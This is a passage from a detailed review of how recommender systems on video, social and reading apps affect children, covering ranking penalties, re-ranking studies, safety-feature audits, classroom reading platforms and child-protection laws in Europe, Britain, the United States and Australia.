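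The age on an account is often wrong too, because many children register as adults. In Children and Screens' *Do Social Media Child Safety and Content Moderation Features Work?*, Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, says it is still important for children's accounts to show their real age, even though the protections for teenagers are not fully effective. A service could also treat all users as children until they show otherwise. That would protect children who gave false birth dates, but adults would have to prove their age to see ordinary films for adults.

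### Penalising unsuitable items

When suitability is a matter of degree, engineers can lower an item's rank instead of removing it:

score = predicted engagement − λ × unsuitability

The number λ (lambda) sets how much engagement the company will give up to avoid unsuitable items. Here are three invented videos for a four-year-old, with both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Video | Engagement | Unsuitability | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
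|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon parody that turns violent | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| Counting song with a brief toy advert | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.575 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Drawing lesson | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With λ at 0.5, the parody still ranks first, so the child is unlikely to notice any effect from the penalty. At 1, the parody drops to last. At 3, the drawing lesson moves above the song because of one short advert.

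A larger λ cannot make up for poor detection. If the software rates the parody's unsuitability at 0.10 instead of 0.60, the parody scores 0.80 when λ is 1 and 0.60 when λ is 3, and ranks first in both cases. A penalised video also stays on the list, where autoplay may eventually reach it.

De Water tested re-ranking on real YouTube recommendations, using videos from an earlier audit by Papadamou's team. The team had labelled each video as suitable for toddlers, irrelevant but harmless, restricted (made for a mature audience) or disturbing (made to look like a children's video). De Water trained a classifier to predict these labels from information such as a video's category, view count, language and the emotional tone of its title. It labelled 49% of new videos correctly, and it identified 37% of the disturbing videos and none of the restricted ones.

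The re-ranking gave each video a score from +2 (suitable) to −2 (disturbing), multiplied by the classifier's confidence. A video judged suitable with 60% confidence therefore scored 1.2. Other versions used the video's category or view count, and two combined all three methods. The table shows which kind of video came first in YouTube's original lists and after one of the combined methods. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other rows from the total.

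| Label of the first video | YouTube's order | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 14% | 62% |
| Irrelevant but harmless | 3% | 10% |
| Restricted | 8% | 20% |
| Disturbing | 1% | 8% |
| No label available | 74% | about 0% |

After re-ranking, suitable videos ranked first far more often, but so did restricted and disturbing ones. De Water attributes this partly to the classifier's mistakes and partly to the many videos that had no label or other data, which the method could not score. The unlabelled videos account for most of the change in the table. They ranked first in three-quarters of YouTube's lists, and re-ranking moved labelled videos of every kind above them.

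A fairer comparison leaves out the lists that began with an unlabelled video. Suitable videos then rise from about 54% to 62% of first places, a much smaller improvement than the jump from 14% to 62%. Restricted and disturbing videos together fall from about 35% to 28%, but disturbing videos alone rise from about 4% to 8%, presumably because their makers design them to pass as suitable.

De Water recommends combining the two approaches by filtering out videos the classifier is confident are inappropriate and re-ranking the rest. This seems sensible, but the filter would let most disturbing videos through if the classifier fails to detect them.

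### When a penalty changes nothing

Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, show that a penalty for harm can have no effect even if detection is perfect. In their model, the platform never recommends harmful items, but users can find them elsewhere. Let *p* be the chance that a user picks something recommended, and *h* the chance that a user who looks elsewhere picks something harmful. The platform maximises clicks minus a penalty for harm:

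p − λ(1 − p)h = p(1 + λh) − λh

If *h* is fixed, the right-hand side rises with *p* for any value of λ. The best policy is therefore to recommend whatever gets the most clicks, just as it would be without the penalty.

The result changes if people's tastes move towards what they choose, because *h* then depends on earlier recommendations. A harmless muscle-building video might make a boy more likely to look for extreme diets on another site. Chee and colleagues simulated this using film ratings, and used parents' guides to define the harmful films. Methods that allowed for changing tastes did up to 77% better than the alternatives at balancing clicks against harm. However, the users were simulated, not real children, and the simulation of teenagers' music listening described earlier went wrong within weeks. The algebra is more useful than the 77% figure, because it shows companies that adding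 a penalty to the formula does not guarantee different recommendations.

### A bedtime reminder that kept people awake

A large field experiment suggests that recommendations can change for weeks after a company briefly promotes one kind of video. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed a campaign on one of China's biggest short-video platforms. The study was not about children. For about a week in 2022, the platform promoted videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It randomly chose 10% of its users and, between 1 and 5 a.m., added a constant to these videos' ranking scores for those users. The boost stopped once a user had received one of the videos.

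Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users who had the boost with 100,000 who did not. About 18% of those with the boost received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Over those eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in recommendations was also 3.9% higher than in the control group, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. Luo and colleagues conclude that the reminders revealed an interest in celebrities and related entertainment that the recommender had underestimated. When users watched the reminders, the system adjusted their feeds in response.

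Because assignment was random, the campaign clearly changed both use and recommendations, but it is less certain why. The mix changed very little in absolute terms, with gaming rising from 3.9% of recommendations to about 4.1%. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% of its former level after the campaign. Some of the shift might have occurred because people who stayed up later received the kinds of video the system recommends at night.

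A company that puts wellbeing messages in a teenager's feed should check what the feed recommends in the following weeks. It could also exclude responses to those messages from the recommender's training data.

### Ranking for learning or quality

A more ambitious change is to replace part of the engagement score with a prediction of what the child will learn. This is attractive because more use did not mean more mastery in the prayer app trial. But the recommender needs feedback on each item, and a single item teaches too little to measure.

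If one story raised vocabulary scores by 0.02 standard deviations, a trial would need about 39,000 children who read it and 39,000 who did not to detect the effect reliably. That is about ten times as many children as used Freadom each day. If a new ranking method raised scores by 0.1 standard deviations over a school year, about 1,600 children in each group would be enough. A company could therefore rank stories by a quicker measure, such as how often children finish them, and occasionally test whether its method improves reading.

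Quiz results arrive quickly, but a recommender rewarded for correct answers could raise its score by choosing stories about things the child already knows. Rewarding improvement would avoid this, but the child would have to take a test before and after each story. Children may also avoid the difficult stories that would teach them most. Kucirkova argues in *The promise and pitfalls of personalised learning with new EdTech* that lasting learning takes effort, which often conflicts with what learners prefer.

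Quality is also hard to score, because people disagree about it, as the scoring of toddlers' digger videos showed, and because human coders can label only a small fraction of YouTube.

### Stated choices, resets and explanations

Companies can also let users correct the recommender with a "not interested" button, a reset or a list of topics. Very young children need a simpler way to do this. *Evaluating recommender systems with and for children* (Gómez, Charisi and Chaudron, 2021) describes StoryTime, a book recommender that uses pictures to find out what children like. Researchers designed it with children.

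People are poor judges of whether such controls work. *A Necessary Evil* (2026), a study of how teenagers understand safety settings, cites an experiment in which people felt more in control when given feed controls, whether the controls worked or acted at random. Instagram users who pressed "not interested" struggled to tell which later changes in their feed it had caused. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a reset button does anything. This matters because a platform could offer buttons that do nothing, as New York alleges TikTok did.

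Test accounts can provide better evidence. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) built up a viewing history on one TikTok account, then cloned the account to try different controls on identical copies. Some copies should use no control, because even identical accounts can receive very different feeds. The paper adds that a change large enough for an audit to detect may still be smaller than users expect.

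From an explanation such as "because you watched Minecraft videos", a child learns why a video appeared but not how to get something else. Showing alternatives may be more useful. *A Necessary Evil* describes research in which Facebook users who saw other versions of their feed became better at explaining how it worked and used those explanations to decide what to do next. It is unknown whether an eight-year-old would do the same.

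### Stopping points

Removing autoplay has better support from research with children than most of these changes, although the trial by Hiniker and colleagues involved only 24 families. Adults have similar complaints. Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 American YouTube users for *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*. Respondents said that autoplay and recommendations mainly made them feel less in control, while search and playlists made them feel more in control. In design sessions, users who came to YouTube for something specific preferred a version that gave them more control, but a child who only wants to avoid boredom may not prefer it.

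An app can also stop after a set number of videos or minutes. The Regulatory Review's *Access Bans and Safety by Design* reports that Meta's settlement with American states requires time limits and restrictions during school hours. Such limits work only if a child can't easily dismiss them. When a teenager's test account reached YouTube's 60-minute limit for short videos, the app offered a button to ignore the limit for the day, according to The Star's *Many child safety features on social apps don’t work, report finds* (2026).

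### A test of 86 safety features

In a report published in June 2026, researchers at New York University and Northeastern University tested 86 safety features that Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had advertised, using accounts registered to children and adults. They found that only 35 worked as advertised and were features a child would realistically encounter or find.

Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* gives the results for the other 51 safety features. The researchers could not trigger nine, and classed 34 as broken or trivially easy to get around. Another eight worked but were hard to find in the settings. Only one in three tools against compulsive use, such as time limits and reminders to take a break, succeeded.

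| Platform | Features tested | Features that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 8 |
| Instagram | 29 | 19 |
| YouTube | 22 | 12 |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 |

These failure counts come from the percentages in Duffy's CNN report, *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*, because those counts add up to 51. Northeastern's chart gives Instagram 20 failures and YouTube 10, which makes the overall total 50.

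Meta called the report "fundamentally flawed" and said some features did not appear because nothing in the tests should have triggered them. Snap said the researchers had deliberately bypassed protections in ways that typical users do not. TikTok said its own review had confirmed that its features work as intended. YouTube cited its own figure that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts said the tools gave them confidence. YouTube and Meta also said that children cannot dismiss the time limits parents set.

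Some of these objections are fair. The researchers did not test parental controls, which may be stronger, although they help only children whose parents set them up. Even if the nine features that the researchers could not trigger are counted as working, 42 of the 86 still failed. *The New York Times*, whose article The Star carried, repeated many of the tests and got the same results.

The total also includes features that deal with messages and bullying, so it doesn't measure recommenders alone. But one TikTok failure did involve recommendation: after a teenager's account searched for material about eating disorders, the app suggested further searches drawn from pro-anorexia communities. TikTok had removed those suggestions by the time a *Times* reporter checked in late June, but a few searches about dieting still filled the suggested page with posts celebrating extreme thinness.

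The features that passed include Instagram's default private accounts for teenagers and TikTok's mode for under-13s, which has no search or messaging. Neither requires a child to find a setting or resist pressing a button. Edelson concludes that companies should make the safest option the default and, for the youngest users, remove risky services instead of adding safeguards to them.

### Kucirkova's objection to personalised reading

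A safe reading app can still leave children too little choice. In *The Learning Value of Personalization in Children's Reading Recommendation Systems*, Kucirkova (2019) reviews recommenders for children aged 2 to 11 and argues that they restrict what children can contribute and give them little say in how the system works. In her later essay, she criticises "like-like" recommendation, in which a child who enjoys one story keeps getting similar ones. Children meet fewer surprises this way, and they learn less from one another when software groups them by similar scores or tastes.

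The best answer to Kucirkova's concern comes from the Freadom trial, where children with unusual tastes gained most from personal recommendations. An editor's list also restricts choice, especially for a child whose interests the editor did not think of. BOLD's *How can children exercise their agency?* shares the concern but accepts that content matched to a child's interests can motivate reluctant learners.

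The trial doesn't refute Kucirkova's argument, because children can finish more stories without having more say or wider interests. But her case rests mainly on theories of learning, not on an experiment in which personalisation narrowed what children read. She would keep personalisation but have systems add deliberately different material, and she warns against confusing this with random selection. A random story may be too hard as well as unfamiliar. A better choice for a girl who reads only about horses might be a story about the sea at the same reading level, perhaps one her class is reading.

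An app could reserve three of its 15 places for stories of this kind. A trial could then show whether children open them and whether their later choices become more varied. If children always skip the three, the app will be slightly worse at finding stories they like and will not have widened their reading.

### Teachers, librarians and classmates

People can supply what a recommender's data leave out. Teachers in the READS programme, for example, gave some children harder books than the computer had picked. Classmates can also recommend books, and Bookji, a social reading platform for schools, encourages this by letting students post the books they are reading, react with emojis and follow one another.

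Neil Grimes and Ellen Pozzi studied 134 seventh and eighth graders who used Bookji for 12 weeks in 2023 at two public schools in New Jersey. They drew on the platform's activity records, observed lessons, ran four student focus groups and interviewed the two school librarians. According to Rutgers, where Grimes is a doctoral student, students often checked what their friends were reading and sometimes preferred friends' suggestions to adults'. Some said they had become more interested in borrowing books, and one librarian noticed a clear increase in loans. The librarians also used the records to personalise their own suggestions and decide what to buy.

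The study had no comparison group, and Grimes and Pozzi acknowledge that Bookji may not have caused the increase. Students at one school were far more active than those at the other, which suggests that the librarian, the timetable and the students mattered as well as the software. The platform was only in English, which may have put off students still learning the language.

Recommendations from classmates can also reproduce the problems of a popularity chart. If most of a class is reading the same fantasy series, a boy who likes books about bridges will get little help from his friends' posts. A librarian who looks out for pupils with unusual interests would help. A weak reader may not want everyone to see that he is reading an easy book, so letting pupils hide a title would help too.

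### Testing a recommender with children

Anyone who changes a recommender for children eventually has to test it with children. Gómez and colleagues recommend deciding which component to test, whose interests to consider, how long to follow the children and which methods to combine. A company may want children to use an app more, a teacher may want them to read better and a parent may want an easy bedtime, and one version of the app may not provide all three.

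Ordinary research methods work less well with children. Their clicks are noisier than adults', and their ratings are unlikely to be reliable when they must weigh several things at once, such as whether a video is fun and accurate. Parents can answer longer questionnaires but estimate their children's device use poorly. A good study would therefore combine activity records with observation, interviews and, if the claim is about reading, a reading test.

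Researchers can find many faults before a child takes part by running the system on stored data, trying it with test accounts and having adults review its lists. A first session with children can then be short, with a parent present and only vetted items in the catalogue. In a larger trial, parents should give consent, and researchers should tell children what will happen in words they understand and let them stop if they want to. Grimes and Pozzi had approval from an ethics board and both school districts, and consent from families. TikTok withheld its safeguard from a tenth of its users without giving them a choice.

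A control group may be the only way to find out whether a safeguard works, but withholding the safeguard becomes harder to justify as evidence for it grows. An independent board could check the results at set dates and give everyone the safeguard as soon as the benefit is clear. If a company can't introduce a safeguard everywhere at once, it could choose at random who gets it first and compare them with the children still waiting, who would go without it for only a few weeks. Neither approach would measure harm that takes years to develop. Researchers would have to follow children for much longer to measure that, and the longer they keep detailed records of what each child reads, the closer the study comes to surveillance. Gómez and colleagues raise the same risk for reading recommenders.

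Children can help to design these tests as well as take part in them. BOLD describes projects in which children collect their own data on a product and work with adults to improve it. In one, 5- to 7-year-olds and their teachers helped to design software for autistic children. Children who use a reading app could tell researchers whether they skipped a story because it was too hard or too babyish, or because it was time for tea. Researchers usually cannot learn this from the app's records.

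## Laws and oversight

Companies can make most of these design changes voluntarily, but several governments now require some of them or soon will. European law requires companies to find and reduce the risks of their recommenders, and British law restricts what they may recommend to a child. New York and California limit the personal data a platform may use to fill a child's feed, and Australia requires platforms to keep under-16s from having accounts.

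| Law | Protects | Effect on recommenders | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Under 18 | Companies must assess and reduce risks | In force |
| UK Online Safety Act | Under 18 | Children's feeds must leave out the most harmful content | In force |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Under 18 | No personalised feed without a parent's consent | Starts 25 January 2027; challenged in court |
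| California SB 976 | Under 18 | No personalised feed without a parent's consent | Courts have refused to block the feed rules; appeal pending |
| California AB 1709 | Under 16 | No personalised feed or autoplay | Starts 1 January 2027; challenged in court |
| Australian minimum age | Under 16 | No account, so no feed tied to one | In force since December 2025 |

### Duties to find and reduce risks

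The European Commission's case against TikTok relies on duties that apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 28 of the Digital Services Act covers far more companies. It requires all online platforms open to minors, except small businesses, to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, and it bans the use of profiling to target advertising at them.

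Article 28 doesn't specify the necessary measures, so the Commission published guidelines in July 2025. They are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies. Better Internet for Kids' *Recommender systems and search features*, written for families, lists what platforms should do: give priority to a child's deliberate choices, such as "show me less of this", avoid relying too much on viewing time, and let children reset their feeds "completely and permanently". The last measure would rule out a reset that soon wears off, as New York alleges TikTok's does.

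Platforms should also explain why they recommended something, but explanations can backfire. *Recommender systems* (2026), a position paper from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, cites research in which explaining how content controls restrict content made young people less likely to use the controls. The explanation may have made them curious about what they were missing.

Australia has no general duty like Europe's yet. Its government expects platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep users safe, and eSafety can make them report on those steps. In April 2026 the government promised a digital duty of care, which would require platforms to prevent foreseeable harms. eSafety supports this and also wants companies to rank items partly by qualities such as authority or diversity, keep testing the effects of their recommenders, and add human review before potentially harmful content spreads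 widely. Authority is a useful standard for news or health advice but not for a video of diggers made for toddlers, so a duty of care for children would need other measures of quality.

### Keeping harmful content out of feeds

Britain's Online Safety Act covers services that let users share content and that children are likely to use. Ofcom's codes for protecting children took effect in July 2025. If a recommender has a medium or high risk of showing children harmful content, the company should keep pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. It should also make other harmful material, such as serious violence or bullying, less prominent. A company may use different measures if it can show they meet the same duties. Ofcom can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

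These rules allow personalisation, so a platform can still use viewing time to choose football videos for a 14-year-old. Audits with test accounts are a good way to check compliance with this kind of rule. To comply, companies have to identify which videos the rules cover and which users are children. Many children are registered as adults, so the codes also call for effective age checks on riskier services.

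### Restricting personalised feeds

New York and California restrict feeds they call "addictive", but neither state's definition requires that anyone find a feed hard to leave. According to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, New York's definition covers feeds of user-shared or user-created content that the platform selects using stored information about the user or device, or the user's past interactions. The law applies to a platform if its users spend at least 20% of their time on such feeds over any six-month period.

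New York's rules exempt private messages, search results and items the user has expressly requested. ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* adds that chronological feeds and posts from accounts a user has chosen to follow are generally exempt. Net Influencer's *New York Sets January 2027 Deadline for Kids Act* explains that, without a parent's consent, under-18s will get a feed from the accounts they follow or select, in a set order such as newest first. Platforms also need separate consent to send minors notifications about restricted feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. Platforms face penalties of up to $5,000 per violation.

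California's SB 976 has a similar definition and also lets parents consent. It now applies only when a company actually knows that a user is a minor, but from January 2027 companies will have to check. They must also let parents limit the time a child spends on a personalised feed, with a default of one hour a day.

For children under 16, California's newer law, AB 1709, prohibits these feeds and adds a ban on autoplay. Common Sense Media, which sponsored the law, says penalties for knowing violations can reach $50,000 per affected child. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) reports that lawmakers first proposed banning under-16s from having accounts, but changed the bill after EPIC and other groups lobbied. KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026) notes that Meta agreed to similar changes in its settlement with the states.

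The text of the law, in CalMatters' *AB 1709* (2026), includes the legislature's reasons for passing it. For several of these, the legislature cites research linking "problematic" social media use to poorer attention, memory and mental health. These are associations, so they don't show that a personalised feed causes the problems. The ban on autoplay has more direct support from the trial in 24 homes, although the children in it were aged 3 to 5. The legislature still calls a minimum age for social media "reasonable and evidence-based", though the final law no longer sets one.

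### Is a feed a form of speech?

American companies argue that choosing posts for a feed is speech protected by the First Amendment, like a newspaper's choice of articles. In a 2024 case, the Supreme Court did not decide how far this applies to algorithms that respond to users' behaviour. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, used the argument against California's SB 976. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected most of its claims in September 2025, according to Reuters' *California limits on 'addictive' social media feeds for children largely upheld* (2025). However, the court ruled against the state's requirement to hide like counts from minors. According to JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law*, it considered this a restriction on content and thought the state could use less restrictive means, such as voluntary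 filters.

The appeals court also said that each company's feed needed its own assessment, so Meta, Google and TikTok sued separately. Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block the feed rules in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Each company had said that its feed carries a message, roughly that the user will find these items interesting. Davila replied that the companies make no such judgement themselves, because they rely on software that predicts engagement from past behaviour. He called the result "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

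The companies also argued that their employees make judgements when they build a recommender, for instance by deciding to maximise engagement. Davila was not persuaded, but the argument has some force, because such decisions involve a view about what is worth watching. YouTube's engineers, for example, design by hand the reward that determines which clicks their model learns from, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give a survey answer relative to a minute of viewing.

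The reasoning in these cases could make it harder for states to require better recommendations. The Ninth Circuit described a range from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect the preferences users reveal through their behaviour. A feed that ranked videos by what the platform's editors considered educational would be closer to the first kind, and so more likely to be protected as speech, than one that maximised viewing time. A state may therefore find it easier to restrict a feed designed for engagement than to regulate one designed for quality.

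The companies have appealed. MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026) reports Meta's claim that the law would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable". The companies also sued over AB 1709 on 4 November. EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments* describes the new lawsuits as mostly a repeat of the old ones, but EPIC filed a brief supporting California in the earlier case, so it is not neutral.

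If higher courts treat feeds as speech, the quality of the evidence will matter more. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, appeals courts have applied "intermediate scrutiny" to SB 976 and to a similar law in Florida. Under this test, a state must show that its law serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

NetChoice sued over the New York rules on 23 November. It had earlier called such laws "categorically unconstitutional" in *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's rulings on California's feed rules, but those rulings do not bind courts in New York, which could rule differently.

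### Minimum ages for accounts

Australia's rule requires platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. Companies face fines of up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face no penalty. YouTube Kids is exempt, as are messaging, gaming and educational services.

The rule applies only to accounts, so a 12-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in, and YouTube will still recommend videos based on what that browser has played. The child no longer has the long viewing history that makes a feed personal, but also loses any protections attached to a teenager's account.

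Early evidence on age bans is mixed. In *Child safety online*, their July 2026 report, Fegert and Melchior, co-chairs of a European Commission panel, say that most minors in countries with such bans get around them. But some have left the riskier services and now have more time for sport and seeing friends. Neither result shows whether children's sleep, mood or reading has changed. Children who claim to be adults to stay on a service may be worse off than before, because they get an adult's feed.

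Fegert and Melchior want an EU-wide restriction on under-13s' access to social media and many other services, including video platforms, some games and AI companions, until companies show that their services are safe by design. They list recommendation algorithms among the risky features. Countries could add restrictions for teenagers. France is proposing a limit of 15, and Denmark is considering one of 16 that parents could lower.

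Requiring companies to prove that their feeds are safe makes sense because they hold the data and can run the experiments. But a company can't easily show that a feed is safe for ten-year-olds while ten-year-olds can't use it. It would need to run small, supervised trials in which parents consent and researchers measure wellbeing. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as safe, since no trial can rule out every small or slow effect.

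### Age checks, privacy and access

To protect children without restricting adults, a platform has to tell them apart. Suppose a service has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 children, and its age check misclassifies 5% of each group. The service will treat 5,000 children as adults and 45,000 adults as children. Almost a third of the people it restricts will be adults, who must then accept a child's feed or provide more proof of age.

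To make age checks less intrusive, New York's rules require platforms to offer at least one method that works without government identification. *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026) describes two alternatives. One scans the user's face, and the other checks whether a mortgage provider, credit card company or utility has the user's email address on record. Each method must pass annual tests of accuracy, security and resistance to cheating.

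The rules restrict how companies use the information they collect, but they also require platforms to keep each user's age status, and the method and date of the check, for at least five years. Regulators need these records to see whether the checks work, but a company could lose or misuse them. *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026) reports the group's complaint that adults would have to give up some privacy to keep their personalised feeds. In *Amending AB 1709 Doesn't Fix It* (2026), the digital rights group EFF makes a similar objection to California's law and says that even the amended version amounts to a ban on access for under-16s.

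That last claim is too strong for a law that lets children keep their accounts, follow people and search, but they do lose something without recommendations. A teenager who has vague symptoms and doesn't know which illness to search for might first hear of it through a recommended video. Consent rules also give parents a veto. Hales and Hawkins (2026), in *Personalization and Youth Online*, a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, warn that parental controls can cut off support for young people in hostile or abusive homes.

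### Is a chronological feed safer?

The American laws are based on the assumption that children are better off with posts in a simple order, such as chronological order. eSafety is more doubtful. It reports that chronological feeds reward accounts that post constantly and can expose users to more abuse and unreliable content, and that users often switch back to engagement-based feeds because they find chronological ones less engaging. If the aim is for children to scroll less, a less engaging feed is partly a success. But most of the research on these feeds concerns political views rather than children, and platforms rarely disclose how many people choose them.

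Hales and Hawkins object that a platform needs some information about users to apply age-appropriate safeguards. Under California's law, parents can select a non-personalised feed that may still take account of a child's age, which partly addresses this objection.

Removing personalisation also does not remove unsuitable content, as the popularity chart in the tests on stored film ratings showed. A feed limited to accounts the child follows would avoid this if those accounts are suitable. It could also prevent the "rabbit hole" that worries the Commission, because lingering on sad videos would not bring more of them, but children could still search for such material.

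eSafety concludes that platforms don't have to choose between chronological order and engagement. They could rank by what users say they want, and predict the preferences of those who don't say from the answers of those who do. With a seven-year-old, the platform would also have to decide whether to give priority to the child's wishes or the parent's.

### Reading apps and school software

New York and California's feed laws regulate feeds of material that users share, so they appear not to cover most reading apps, whose stories come from publishers or the company itself. Freadom's recommender uses a child's past behaviour much as TikTok's does, but its catalogue would exempt it. Pupils post about books on Bookji, but posts from classmates they have chosen to follow would generally be exempt too. The British and European duties described here also concentrate on services where users share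 content. YouTube Kids is a harder case because its recommender selects videos uploaded by users.

Reading apps and school software have to follow privacy law. In the United States, companies generally need a parent's consent to collect personal data online from children under 13, though schools can sometimes give it for educational uses, and a separate law protects pupils' school records. Europe's data protection law also gives children's data extra protection. These rules limit what a company may collect and share, but they don't cover the quality of its recommendations. The EU's AI Act goes somewhat further and treats software as high-risk if schools use it to evaluate learning, including when the results steer what a pupil learns next. This could cover a program that tests reading and sets the next exercise, but probably not one that ranks stories by how often children finish them.

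Hales and Hawkins argue that regulators should look at the purpose of personalisation. A learning platform that records completed lessons to choose the next exercise may collect the same kind of data as a social platform that records scrolling to prolong use, but Hales and Hawkins consider the learning platform much less risky. They warn that rules written for social platforms could damage learning platforms.

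The distinction is useful, but a good purpose doesn't guarantee a good ranking objective. The company behind Freadom wanted children to learn English, for example, but its recommender ranked stories by predicted engagement. Regulators would therefore need to check what the software maximises as well as the company's purpose.

Much of the remaining oversight falls to whoever buys the software. A school can ask what the recommender maximises, who checks the catalogue, whether teachers can override its choices, and whether any trial has measured its effect on reading. It can make the contract conditional on the answers. Parents who download an app themselves do not have this bargaining power.

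### What YouTube's privacy settlement changed

One earlier rule about children's video has been in place long enough to study. In 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle claims by the US Federal Trade Commission and New York State that YouTube had illegally collected children's data. From January 2020 creators had to say which videos were made for children. YouTube stopped personalised advertising on those videos and switched off comments and some other features.

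In *COPPAcalypse?*, a study named after the American children's privacy law, the economists Garrett Johnson, Tesary Lin and colleagues compared children's channels with others before and after the change. They estimated that children's channels produced about 13% less content and lost roughly a fifth of their views. Viewing also became more concentrated on the largest children's channels. The pandemic began two months after the change, but it probably increased children's viewing, so it is unlikely to explain the fall.

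The settlement did not stop YouTube from recommending children's videos, so it didn't test a feed without personalisation. Creators earned less from each view, and viewers lost some of the features that had led them back to a channel. Either change could have reduced views. The study suggests that a rule about advertising can change the catalogue a recommender draws on. It doesn't show whether the videos that disappeared were worth watching or what children did instead.

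The new American laws could allow a better test of how recommendation systems affect children. Researchers could compare teenagers in New York with those in neighbouring states before and after January 2027, using the difference-in-differences method from the study of Italian pupils. In California, they could compare children just under and just over 16. False birth dates, parental consent and court orders would weaken these comparisons. Because Meta's settlement covers nearly every state, the comparisons may be clearer for TikTok and YouTube than for Instagram.

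### What auditors and researchers need

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request unpublished data to study systemic risks. eSafety says the law has improved transparency, but that platforms define and collect their figures differently, which makes risk assessments and audits inconsistent.

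| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Did the recommender lead a child to a video? | Everything displayed, and whether each view came from a search, subscription, recommendation or autoplay |
| Did the ranking increase exposure to harmful content? | The child's actual feed, and what a popularity chart or random choice would have shown at the same moment |
| Does a safeguard work? | Test groups and results for every relevant A/B test, including those that found no difference |
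| Does a feed affect mood, sleep or reading? | Questionnaires or reading tests, linked to the test groups with consent |
| Do age checks work? | Error rates for users whose real age is known, and the outcomes of appeals |

Platforms already hold much of the data for the first three questions. To answer the fourth, somebody has to ask children how they are or test their reading, because existing logs cannot replace this. A regulator could require a company to do this when it tests a major change to its feed, and to have an outside team choose the measures in advance.

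To know whether New York's law covers them under its 20% threshold, platforms must measure how much time users spend on personalised feeds. The best-known estimate for YouTube dates from 2018. If the state published these measurements separately for minors, researchers would have a much better idea of how much of children's viewing takes place on such feeds.

Publishing totals like these poses little risk to privacy, but publishing individual viewing histories is riskier, because a record of what a child watched at night can reveal an illness or a fear. Researchers can study these records inside a secure system that lets them take out only statistics, and a second team can check the analysis by rerunning it there.
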